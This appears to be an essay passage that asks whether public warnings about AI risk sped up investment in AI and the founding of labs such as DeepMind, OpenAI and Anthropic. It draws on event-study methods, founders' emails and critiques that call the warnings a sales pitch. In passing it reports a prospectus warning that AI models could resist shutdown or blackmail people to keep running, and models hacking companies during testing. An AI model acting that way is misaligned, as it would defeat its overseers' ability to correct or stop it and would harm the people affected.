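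The result is also limited evidence about AI investment, because the firms that gained were mostly users of AI. Eisfeldt and colleagues argue that investors expected these firms to save on labor, and they support this with data on job postings and profits. A rise in such a firm's share price does not fund the training of a larger model. The study does show that a demonstration could change investors' minds about AI within days, more than three months before the pause letter.

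Later releases seem to have mattered too. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares firms whose shares are more and less sensitive to a common AI factor around major model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The more sensitive firms did especially well around these releases. But an important part of their advantage built up gradually at other times, so individual launches can't account for all of it. Earnings reports, rumors and, in principle, warnings could also have contributed.

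### An event study of the warnings

A search found no event study of the pause letter or the extinction statement, though one may exist. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) comes closest. It sorts the recurring themes in 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risk from 2016 to 2025 into types of risk, then tests whether shares that moved with news about each type earned different returns. Coverage grew from 0.31% of the newspaper's articles in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, but only the factor labeled misinformation had a reliable link to returns, and it peaked mostly on news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. The news themes yielded no usable factor for the category closest to the extinction statement, which covers the safety and failures of AI systems themselves.

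This gives little support to the idea that investors take warnings as a reason to buy. But it doesn't test that idea, because Shen looks at how risk news relates to returns over a decade without singling out the days when the warnings appeared.

Somebody could run the direct test with public data. For each company, they would first estimate how its shares normally move with the market, using the months before the warning. The abnormal return of company $i$ on day $t$ is then

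$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (\alpha_i + \beta_i R_{mt})$$

where $R_{it}$ is the company's actual return, $R_{mt}$ is the market's, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ come from the earlier months. Adding up the abnormal returns over a day or two gives the effect of the news, if there was no other news.

The choice of companies would matter more than the arithmetic. A warning could raise the value of AI companies by advertising what AI can do, or lower it by making regulation more likely. If the researcher looked only at Nvidia, the two effects could cancel out, and investors would seem not to have reacted. The pause letter could help separate the effects because it called for a halt to training systems beyond GPT-4, but not to using GPT-4. A pause would have hurt companies that sell chips for ever larger training runs much more than an insurer hoping to automate its paperwork. So if investors took the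 letter as news about AI's power, the insurer's shares should have risen, whatever happened to Nvidia's.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, uses a similar comparison to study Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. They compare firms with different levels of exposure to the ban because nobody can say how a whole stock market would have moved without it. The same method could be applied fairly directly to the warnings.

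The timing of the warnings would make their effect on share prices hard to isolate, though. The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023 but reached most of the press a week later, after leaking, so it is hard to say when investors learned of it. Google had opened Bard to the public the day before the letter's date, banks were failing that month, and Italy announced its ban on ChatGPT at the end of March. The extinction statement has a clearer date but a bigger complication, because Nvidia's forecast had added about $200 billion to the company's value less than a week earlier. A researcher would have to measure price changes over hours instead of days, and shares in AI companies move so much anyway that only a fairly large effect would stand out.

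Even a clear result would answer only part of the question, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in 2023 and a rise in Nvidia's share price isn't the same as an order for its chips. For private investment, the memos in which venture funds explained their decisions to their partners would be useful evidence. Researchers could also show professional investors the same description of an AI company, add a warning about extinction for a random half of them, and compare how much each group would invest.

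### Users, revenue, scaling and price

Besides the warnings, the most obvious explanation for the later investment is the growth in users, which was enough to show companies that the technology mattered without a letter from worried scientists. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with two and a half years for Instagram, and had about 800 million by November 2025.

Revenue explains the later spending better than the earlier spending. When Microsoft was planning its $10 billion investment, Semafor described OpenAI as a company that hadn't yet worked out its business model, so Microsoft was betting on sales that didn't yet exist. By August 2025, Altman was telling reporters over dinner that OpenAI made a profit on inference, which means running finished models for users, and would be "a very profitable company" if it didn't have to pay for training. He also said that most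 of what it was building was for inference. His account was unaudited, but if it is roughly right, much of the new capacity was meant to serve people who were already using the product.

Scaling gave companies a reason to spend before they had customers. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that language models improve in a fairly regular way as developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. An investor who believes this can expect that buying more chips will produce a better model. Microsoft evidently thought this way, since the first item in its January 2023 announcement was more investment in supercomputers to speed up OpenAI's research. Epoch AI's index shows that the best models have kept improving since then, so believers in scaling have had little reason to stop spending.

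In February 2025 Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. His example was a roughly 150-fold drop in the price per token (a short piece of text) between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. His own rule would give a drop of less than 20-fold over that period, so it is safer to say only that prices fell fast. Cheaper AI doesn't automatically bring in more money, because after a tenfold price drop customers have to use more than ten times as much before they spend more in total.

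All four explanations start from what AI systems did or what people did with them. None rules out the possibility that the warnings also contributed. A company could have bought chips because its customers wanted a chatbot, and bought a few more because its chairman had read that AI might outstrip humanity. But anyone who thinks the warnings were a major cause has to explain what they added to reasons that already look sufficient.

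### Later spending, and ChatGPT itself

The warnings of 2023 came too late to have caused the decisions that started the rush, but most of the money was spent after them. Capital spending at the big technology companies took off only in 2024, when all of those warnings were public, so the dates can't rule out their influence on most of the spending. Companies probably kept spending for the reasons they had given at the start, since their competitors and customers were the same. Even so, a warning could have made the existing rush somewhat bigger, or influenced people outside these companies, such as a minister deciding on a budget.

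The dates also don't rule out that warnings made before OpenAI existed sped up AI development. If fear of AI helped lead to the company's founding in 2015, we would expect this order of events.

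## Did fear of AI help found the companies that now race?

On 3 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Sam Altman tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can do practically any mental task a person can. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people in Altman's circle interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind raise money when the subject was far outside respectable discussion, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot (2023), a small newsletter, reproduced the tweet.

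Altman is not a neutral witness, because Yudkowsky had been telling people that companies like OpenAI would get everyone killed, and in the tweet Altman assigns him part of the responsibility. But Altman was present when OpenAI began, and some of what he said can be checked against other people's recollections and a set of old emails.

### DeepMind

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, didn't get his interest in AGI from Yudkowsky. TIME reports that more than two decades ago, when he was a software engineer and had just read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he first estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took the forecast seriously enough to start a PhD in 2003. In 2009 he met Demis Hassabis at University College London, and the next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

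Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that trends in computing had persuaded him AGI was near enough to work on. Kurzweil expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, and Legg concluded that this would give people more and more reason to look for algorithms that could use them. Legg also said he had worried about the safety of AGI since well before DeepMind, so fear was one of his motives, but it was not his reason for thinking AGI was near.

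According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), all three DeepMind founders had some connection to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, a wealthy technology investor. Hassabis spent a year preparing for a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco, where he planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, about $2.25 million at the time, and became DeepMind's first major investor.

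Thiel already belonged to Yudkowsky's circle. The New Atlantis describes them together on a panel at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the idea that machine intelligence will soon transform the world. Thiel said that once he had found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". The charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) interviewed Yudkowsky's employer, the Singularity Institute, and recorded that Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it brought in over the past year. The first AGI company therefore got its first big investment through a network that existed largely because of concern about AI.

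Thiel himself may not have invested out of concern, though. According to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, he was comfortable with the investment partly because it was contrarian, and by late 2012 he had stopped putting money in because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. If he had invested out of fear of what others might build, he probably wouldn't have lost interest when they started building it.

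Elon Musk is a better example of fear leading to investment. About two years after the party, he told Hassabis over lunch at SpaceX that he wanted to colonize Mars so that people could escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work so long as superintelligent machines didn't follow them there. Musk hadn't thought of that, Metz and colleagues write, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. His investment fits the critics' claim that warning people AI might destroy humanity leads them to fund it, but he heard the warning privately, from a founder who was looking for money.

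Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, wanted to buy DeepMind after seeing its system play Atari games. Google paid $650 million for the company, almost 300 times what Thiel had put in. The founders' fears affected the terms of the sale. They insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but would not accept those conditions.

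### OpenAI and the emails of 2015

Altman proposed what became OpenAI in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, and the email came out in their later lawsuit. He thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran, could start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the project would support all regulation. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

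Fear is clearly part of Altman's reasoning, because he would have had no reason to ask whether humanity could be stopped from developing something harmless. Both men had also read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's long account of the danger, so a public warning had reached them. But a reader could take the danger just as seriously and not start a company. Altman also needed to believe that nobody could prevent AI and that Google was the wrong company to build it first.

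On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The lab would try to build the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement", and a board of five would decide how to use it. They had also been planning a letter in favor of regulation. Altman thought they should "wait for this to get going" and then release the letter, with a message that starting the lab had made him think about what constraints the world needed. He was happy to leave Musk's name off it, and suspected that more people would support it by then. Musk answered "Agree on all".

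So two people who thought AI was dangerous were preparing a warning but decided to start an AI company first. They put building ahead of regulation when the project was only a few emails old. The delay may not have mattered, since few politicians in 2015 had heard of AGI, and Altman may have been right that the head of a new lab would get a better hearing.

In the better-known story, OpenAI began with a quarrel. Metz and colleagues describe Musk's birthday party in July 2015, where Page said that digital minds would one day compete with humans and the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist". A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers, which led to the company. The quarrel probably hardened Musk's views, but he had agreed to Altman's plan the month before. (Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the argument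 to 2013, which would fit better.)

In either version, Musk's fear was mostly about who would control AI. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news", because he thought its philosophy was to have one mind rule the world. His co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever shared this worry and eventually came to have it about Musk too. During a fight over control of OpenAI, they told him that its goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that it made no sense to create a structure in which he could become the dictator.

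Fear of DeepMind in particular, unlike fear of AI in general, gives people a reason to start a second laboratory and to hurry, because that laboratory has to beat DeepMind. In another email from that month, Musk told his co-founders to give the company "a high sense of urgency". OpenAI (2024) published the email in response to Musk's lawsuit, as part of a selection chosen to support its side of the case, but he wrote it years before the dispute.

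The mission also made hiring cheaper. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff. He told Musk that the recruits weren't worried, and quoted them joking that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Two months later Brockman listed the founding team's pay as $275,000 a year plus a small stake in Y Combinator. One member had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Some of them probably came for the freedom to publish or for the colleagues. Still, a new laboratory that claimed to be protecting the world could hire people even though Google and Facebook could outbid it, and without those recruits it would have been a much weaker competitor.

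This supports part of Altman's tweet. Fear of AI did help start OpenAI, but in his own email Altman gave Google as the reason to act, so "critical" is a strong word for Yudkowsky's role.

### Anthropic and its "moderate accelerationists"

Dario Amodei led the work on OpenAI's large language models up to GPT-3, released in 2020. He thought the company's $1 billion deal with Microsoft was making it too commercial. According to Metz and colleagues, he and other researchers tried to get the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. In 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic, planning to build AI under very tight controls. Two years later the company accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

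Safety was the stated reason for the split, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. But unlike Musk in 2012, the people who left were already building frontier AI, so fear didn't bring them into the field. The split created a second leading team to compete with OpenAI and took away some of OpenAI's best researchers.

In a 2025 essay, a former supporter of Anthropic called its founders "moderate accelerationists". Most of the essay's evidence is about their earlier work at OpenAI. They helped write the 2020 paper on how language models improve with size, then built GPT-3 and published their method, which gave competitors the means and a reason to copy it. By the critic's figures, the team increased training data 100-fold, model size 1,000-fold and computing power 10,000-fold in three years. No other company was ready to do the same. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind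 these models, but even after GPT-3 its head of AI research couldn't persuade executives to invest heavily in such models. The critic guessed that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

The researchers gave safety as a reason for scaling up. They expected somebody to do it soon anyway, and wanted to be ahead so they would have time to make the most capable models safe before release. Some also worried about a "hardware overhang". If developers hold back while chips keep improving, whoever finally builds a large model can use all that computing power at once, and AI may advance too suddenly for anyone to adapt. Building larger models early would spread the change over more years.

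People who accepted that last argument intended AI to arrive sooner, so its earlier arrival wasn't a perverse effect of their fear. The critic replied that OpenAI didn't behave as if it believed the argument. Altman later asked the United Arab Emirates to invest massively in chip manufacturing, which would add to the hardware he had described as a danger.

An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 responded that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong, and that one of its main sources, the journalist Karen Hao, was unreliable on the company. The employee gave few details, so the reply mainly shows that at least one early insider rejects the account. The guess of a few years depends more on whether Google would have stayed cautious, and for how long, than on what happened inside Anthropic.

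The essay also criticized the people who had funded Anthropic. One of them, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gives much of his money to AI safety. He described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He said that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so if he had said no, ordinary venture capitalists would probably have funded the company from the start, perhaps at a better valuation. He didn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

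Tallinn profits if Anthropic does well, but the billions from Amazon and Google suggest he was right that his money was replaceable. His approval may have been harder to replace. He conceded that investors who cared about safety might have helped Anthropic recruit early on, though he wasn't sure. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had written about AI risk for years, turned down the chance to invest mainly because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans. Tallinn also accepted that the criticism is fair if an investor ought to choose as though deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. One cautious investor who stays out changes very little, but if all of them had stayed out and told their friends not to work there, Anthropic might have grown more slowly at first.

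Anthropic's founding may even have affected when ChatGPT appeared. The *Infinity Machine* *Book review* says that OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic had built one but was holding it back. The failure of OpenAI's more specialized products was probably another reason for the release. If the rumor mattered, Anthropic helped set off the rush just by existing, even though it was founded to be careful. But the rumor may have moved the release by only weeks or months, since OpenAI already had the chatbot.

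### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk left OpenAI in February 2018 after failing to get control of it. According to OpenAI's timeline of its dispute with Musk, he started a new company, xAI, in March 2023, the same month he signed the pause letter. He announced the company within months.

Musk's plan to create a rival to OpenAI was probably a few weeks older than the letter. The blogger thezvi reported it in *ai 2*, an issue of a regular newsletter that also covers as news a statement OpenAI published in late February 2023. According to thezvi, Musk wanted a rival because he thought ChatGPT was "too woke", a complaint about its politics that had little to do with extinction.

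Musk stood to benefit from the halt he signed for. He had no model as powerful as GPT-4, so it would have barely restricted him while giving him six months to catch up. But he had been saying for years that AI was dangerous, including when he had no AI company to protect. He may have wanted a pause and also wanted to be in the race if there wasn't one, as Altman had in 2015. His other old complaint, that a big corporation might control AI, is harder to reconcile with his later actions, since he has merged his AI company into a trillion-dollar conglomerate.

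Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company named after its stated goal. He had helped start OpenAI on the same reasoning. By 2024 the largest companies were spending tens of billions of dollars a year, so one more laboratory probably made little difference to the overall pace of AI development.

### Would others have built it anyway?

Large companies wanted AI before anyone at OpenAI feared Google. In the fall of 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students published a paper on a neural network that recognized common objects in pictures far more accurately than scientists had expected. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered them $12 million to join it. Hinton instead held an auction, in which Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind took part. DeepMind dropped out early. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million, while the price was still rising,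 because he and his students wanted to work for Google. The quality of the research and the hope of profit are enough to explain the bids.

Google also had far more GPUs, the chips used to train AI. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI published, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had around 100,000, compared with OpenAI's 600.

When Patel asked Legg where AI would be without DeepMind, he said that the company had accelerated capabilities, but that the counterfactual was hard to judge. "Maybe we've sped things up a bit", he said, but a lot of it would have happened before too long anyway, since researchers about to publish an idea often find that somebody else has nearly the same one. He added that DeepMind had nothing to do with ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs behind the results that first drew investment to the field. Legg worries about AI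 and spent his career building it, so he has a reason to prefer this answer, but other evidence supports him. His 2001 forecast relied on the growth of computing and data, which led him to expect that developers would start training models in the 2020s on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. They did, so the rough timing of AI progress may depend more on those trends than on any one company.

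A rough date still leaves room for a difference of several years, and Google's record suggests that ideas and chips weren't enough. Google kept its chatbot LaMDA from general release until ChatGPT forced it to respond. DeepMind underestimated the value of scaling around 2019 and fell behind for a while. OpenAI was unusual in its willingness to spend most of what it had on making one kind of model larger, and then to let the public use it. If that willingness was rare, OpenAI could have sped up AI's development substantially, even though its researchers used methods that everyone in the field knew.

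Mallaby leans toward thinking a race was inevitable. His reviewer isn't convinced, because much of the book's evidence describes Altman and Musk starting one for personal reasons. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into a single careful project. In August 2015 he held the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX, with Musk there, and by Mallaby's account he felt double-crossed when OpenAI appeared a few months later. But his project would have belonged to Google, and Facebook and Baidu had already shown they wanted AI of their own. It might have stayed ahead for a while, but it probably couldn't have stopped every other company from competing.

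Some people accept that the founders made AI arrive sooner and think this was for the best. Replying to the 2025 essay, one defender of the labs argued that if nobody had built large language models when OpenAI did, somebody would have built them later on much better chips. Progress would then have been faster, leaving less time to study each model, and nobody running the leading companies would have cared about the risk. The essayist answered that the race after ChatGPT had itself brought heavy investment in better chips, so late starters would have had worse hardware than the defender assumed. The defender agreed about the chips but still thought that starting earlier made progress more gradual.

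Fear did influence who leads the field. The heads of the leading labs signed the extinction statement, unlike Meta's leaders. If the worried founders had stayed away, Google would probably still have become a leading developer, but with less cautious people running its AI research. Meta or Microsoft might have taken the places of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The effect on speed is much less certain. For OpenAI, it depends on the chance that nobody would have founded a similar laboratory without the fear, and on how much time OpenAI saved. As an illustration, if the chance is 50% and OpenAI brought large language models forward by two years, the expected acceleration from fear is one year. If the chance is 20% and the gain was six months, it is about five weeks. The 2015 emails make the higher chance more plausible, because Altman began by asking whether anyone could stop AI. But emails can't show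 how long Google would have waited without OpenAI, and most of the disagreement is about that.

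## Do warnings of danger sell AI?

Founders who were afraid of AI still had to raise money and find customers, and many critics think talking about their fears helped them do both. On this view, a company that warns its technology could end civilization is also advertising how powerful the technology is.

### How a warning could work as an advertisement

Anyone who believes a warning that AI could kill everyone must also believe that AI is, or soon will be, extremely powerful. Customers will pay to use that power, and investors will pay for a share of the profits. A company that gives this warning also gains credibility, because companies don't usually volunteer bad news about what they sell.

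In *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson described how warnings of danger can add credibility. She wrote that studies going back to the 1940s show an argument can be more persuasive if the speaker admits its weaknesses, especially when the audience is educated or skeptical. This could apply to professional investors, who are usually both.

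The argument can fail at several points. A danger suggests that a machine is powerful only if it comes from the machine being good at something. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice is dangerous because it is bad at its job. A machine that nobody can control might be very powerful and still be worth little to its owner. Investors also need the company to keep its profits, and a frightening enough warning might lead a government to ban the product or take a share of the business. Finally, an admission makes a speaker credible only if the audience thinks it goes against the speaker's interests, so the warnings should become less persuasive once people decide they are advertising.

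### From criti-hype to "doom trolling"

Lee Vinsel, who coined the word criti-hype, is a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, according to Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that can't do what their sellers claim, traces the term to his writing in 2021 and defines it as criticism that "both needs and feeds" a technology's hype. One of its examples is emotion AI, software that supposedly detects people's feelings. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, which would be possible only if the software worked very well. Campaigners then got lawmakers to focus on the harm the software was actually doing.

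Critics who engage in criti-hype in this sense have nothing to sell. They mistakenly believe the sales pitch and object to powers that the product doesn't have. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists benefits that companies get from such talk, including better publicity, more influence over regulation, and less pressure over copyright and surveillance. It also lists more investment, because belief in extremely powerful AI fuels "global races" to build it.

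Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, wrote *The AI Con*, a book against the AI industry's claims. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender said that "doomerism is another kind of AI hype", because saying that a system will kill us all implies that it is very powerful. In her account, the people who expect AI to solve every problem and the people who expect it to kill everyone agree that it is coming soon and that nobody can stop it.

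Bender and Hanna think both groups overestimate AI's power. Bender describes a language model as a system that models which bits of words go together. If she is right, an investor swayed by a warning is paying for power that AI doesn't have. Her view was easier to believe in 2023. By September 2026, AI models had hacked companies and broken into government websites during testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

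More recent critics make an argument that doesn't depend on AI being weak. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argued in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. He wrote that if a technology could wipe out civilization, people will assume it can handle some of their email. He thinks the industry needs this kind of claim because AI costs so much, and because companies that want to be the most valuable in history have to be selling something extraordinary.

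The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* applied the argument to a long essay on AI's dangers that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published in January 2026. The magazine called the essay a "pitch deck", the slides a founder shows to investors. Amodei urges caution by describing AI as the most consequential technology in history, but that description also appeals to investors. He also presents Anthropic as the responsible company, a moral claim that gives people a reason to choose it over its rivals.

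In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls this style of publicity "doom trolling". He asks readers to imagine Ford warning in a glossy report that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist.

### Do the speakers mean it?

These critics accuse people who warn about AI of not believing their own warnings, profiting from them, or speeding up AI as a whole. Each accusation could be true without the others. Geoffrey Hinton left Google and then spoke about the danger, so it is hard to accuse him of selling its products, but his warning might still have convinced an investor that AI works. A company can also profit from a warning it believes, or use one to win customers from a rival without speeding up AI as a whole.

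Newport's main argument is that if the companies believe their own warnings, they should stop immediately and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, he thinks they are frightening millions of people to make a few shareholders richer. Many people at these companies would reject both descriptions. Like Altman in 2015, they think somebody will build AI anyway, and they want a more careful company to do it first. Newport rejects this reasoning and wants them to stop posing as "reluctant stewards of an inevitable technology". It may well be a bad reason to build AI, but they could sincerely believe it, so continuing to build doesn't show that they are lying.

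One of Newport's readers compared the AI companies to the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew their products were harmful and kept selling them. Another pointed out that the oil companies hid the danger while the AI companies publicize it, presumably for the same reason, to raise their share price. Both industries could have judged their customers correctly, because danger can make AI seem more powerful, but climate change doesn't make oil seem like a better fuel.

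Staff at the AI companies say their warnings are sincere. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." A departing employee has less reason to promote a company than its chief executive does. What people did before they had anything to sell is even better evidence. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was already publishing in 2019, two years before the company existed, on how AI systems might come to pursue unintended goals.

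*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) defends Elon Musk in a similar way. Some critics had called his warnings a trick to win the AI race, but two years before the first such accusation, he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial. The gift is decent evidence that he was worried, but it doesn't rule out that he gained from the warnings. He has since helped start two AI companies.

Motives can also be mixed. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, called the chief executives' warnings "part fundraising", some self-justification and probably a little ego. Paul Keary, who runs a consultancy that advises executives, told Axios that some of the chief executives are genuinely concerned.

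Professors such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who signed both warnings of 2023, had no AI model to sell. They might gain attention or research money, but not customers, so it is hard to dismiss those warnings as a corporate plot. But even sincere warnings could attract investors, and if they do, an independent expert's warning is probably more effective than one from a company with shares to sell. *Views on AI aren't binary* makes much the same point about academics who promote corporate interests without meaning to.

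### Models too dangerous to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly fluent paragraphs, and held back the full version because it thought people might misuse it. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. Olson concluded that nothing happened, except that people became more intrigued by what OpenAI was building.

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in the same year that OpenAI warned about GPT-2. The warning may have helped attract the investment, but the model's abilities could also have done so. GPT-2 was a real technical advance, and OpenAI published samples of its writing along with the warning.

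Because OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, outsiders couldn't test it and had to take the company's word for how good it was. A warning can inflate a product's reputation most when nobody can try the product. ChatGPT, by contrast, became famous because anyone could try it, and the intrigue over GPT-2 was small compared with its success.

Anthropic held back a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. The company said Mythos could find previously unknown security flaws in operating systems and browsers, and was too dangerous to distribute. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, so that they could help protect important software before a wider release. Anthropic promoted all this with a blog post and what Olson called a "slick video". She thought it was difficult, without any insight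 into the model, to say how much of the warning was scaremongering.

The companies with access could judge the warning better because they could check reports of security flaws in their own software. Exaggeration would therefore have been riskier for Anthropic than it was for OpenAI in 2019. Restricting the model also meant giving up sales to everyone else. A cynic could answer that scarcity is an old sales technique and that having Apple and Amazon among the first users is good publicity.

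Anthropic didn't give up those sales for long. On 9 June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a "Mythos-class" model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*, Fable 5 passes sensitive cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic said its safeguards activate in fewer than 5% of sessions. The two-month delay is compatible with real caution, since the company used the time to add protections. But it was also short enough that Anthropic could get the publicity in April and still earn most of the revenue, starting in June.

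### Warnings on the way to the stock market

The accusation that warnings about AI are a sales tactic became much more common in June 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both issued warnings and applied to sell shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Funding or launch |
|---|---|---|
| January | Amodei's essay on AI's dangers | |
| February | | Anthropic raises $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion |
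| April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | |
| Late May | | Anthropic raises $65 billion at a reported valuation of $965 billion |
| 1 June | | Anthropic files confidentially for a share offering |
| First week of June | Anthropic's paper *When AI builds itself* calls for a coordinated slowdown or pause | |
| 8 June | OpenAI proposes an international body able to slow AI | OpenAI files confidentially for a share offering |
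| 9 June | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 |
| 10 June | Amodei calls for binding regulation | |

Anthropic (2026) did not mention danger in the short notice announcing its own filing. The Next Web offered two readings of the sequence. In the charitable one, the companies believe the risks are real and want rules that would also bind their competitors. In the less charitable one, calls for international coordination require no sacrifice from the companies and protect their reputations in case something goes wrong.

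Critics quoted in The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* disagreed about what the companies hoped to gain. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, said that talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing" to calm a public backlash. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that would sideline its competitors. Neither explanation depends on danger making AI look powerful, since Marcus suspects the companies wanted to seem less threatening and Sacks thinks Anthropic was trying to influence the government.

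Anthropic's prospectus, the legal document that describes a company to possible shareholders, is a better test of whether danger sells shares. The public version, which appeared in October, devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk. SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to its risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models could resist shutdown or use blackmail to keep themselves running. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

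Those pages aren't much of an advertisement. Companies list everything that could go wrong partly because investors can sue over omitted risks. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that long lists are common. Anthropic also described many of the dangers as threats to its business. For example, a serious accident with any company's model could lead to a public backlash and regulation that would hurt Anthropic.

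In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi examined the prospectus closely and thought that Anthropic had played down the danger. He wrote that it mentions existential risk only briefly, and that Anthropic seemed to want credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. If Anthropic's leaders thought that extinction was a good selling point, we would expect them to emphasize it in a prospectus, though their lawyers may have made the final decision.

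In their letter to shareholders, which is closer to a sales pitch, Anthropic's founders do connect danger with power, writing that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". They present danger as a consequence of power, whereas the critics argue that warnings of danger suggest power, but a reader ends up with both ideas either way.

The offering went ahead in November and was the largest in history. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, compared with $75 billion for SpaceX in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It sold the shares at $83 each, and Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that they opened 34% higher on 19 November, at $111.50. That price briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. The same day, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to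 make AI systems safe and said Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

Years of warnings and 93 pages of risks didn't keep investors away, but they may have bought in spite of the warnings or without thinking about them. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), the S&P analyst Naveen Sarma said investors weren't asking whether a company might end civilization. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said they were focused on revenue, although he thought the attention was welcome just before a share offering.

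Other investors quoted by Axios were more worried. Paul Kedrosky said some feared that talk of doom would backfire by leading the White House to take a stake in the company, which would leave shareholders with less. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was far more worried about ordinary security failures, which he compared to the faulty update that wiped out a good part of the security company CrowdStrike's market value. Trevor Noren, of the research firm Sage Road, told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models gave small investors "every reason to question" whether AI companies could keep growing, and an investor who thinks this way takes a warning as a reason to pay less.

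### An advertisement with tombstones

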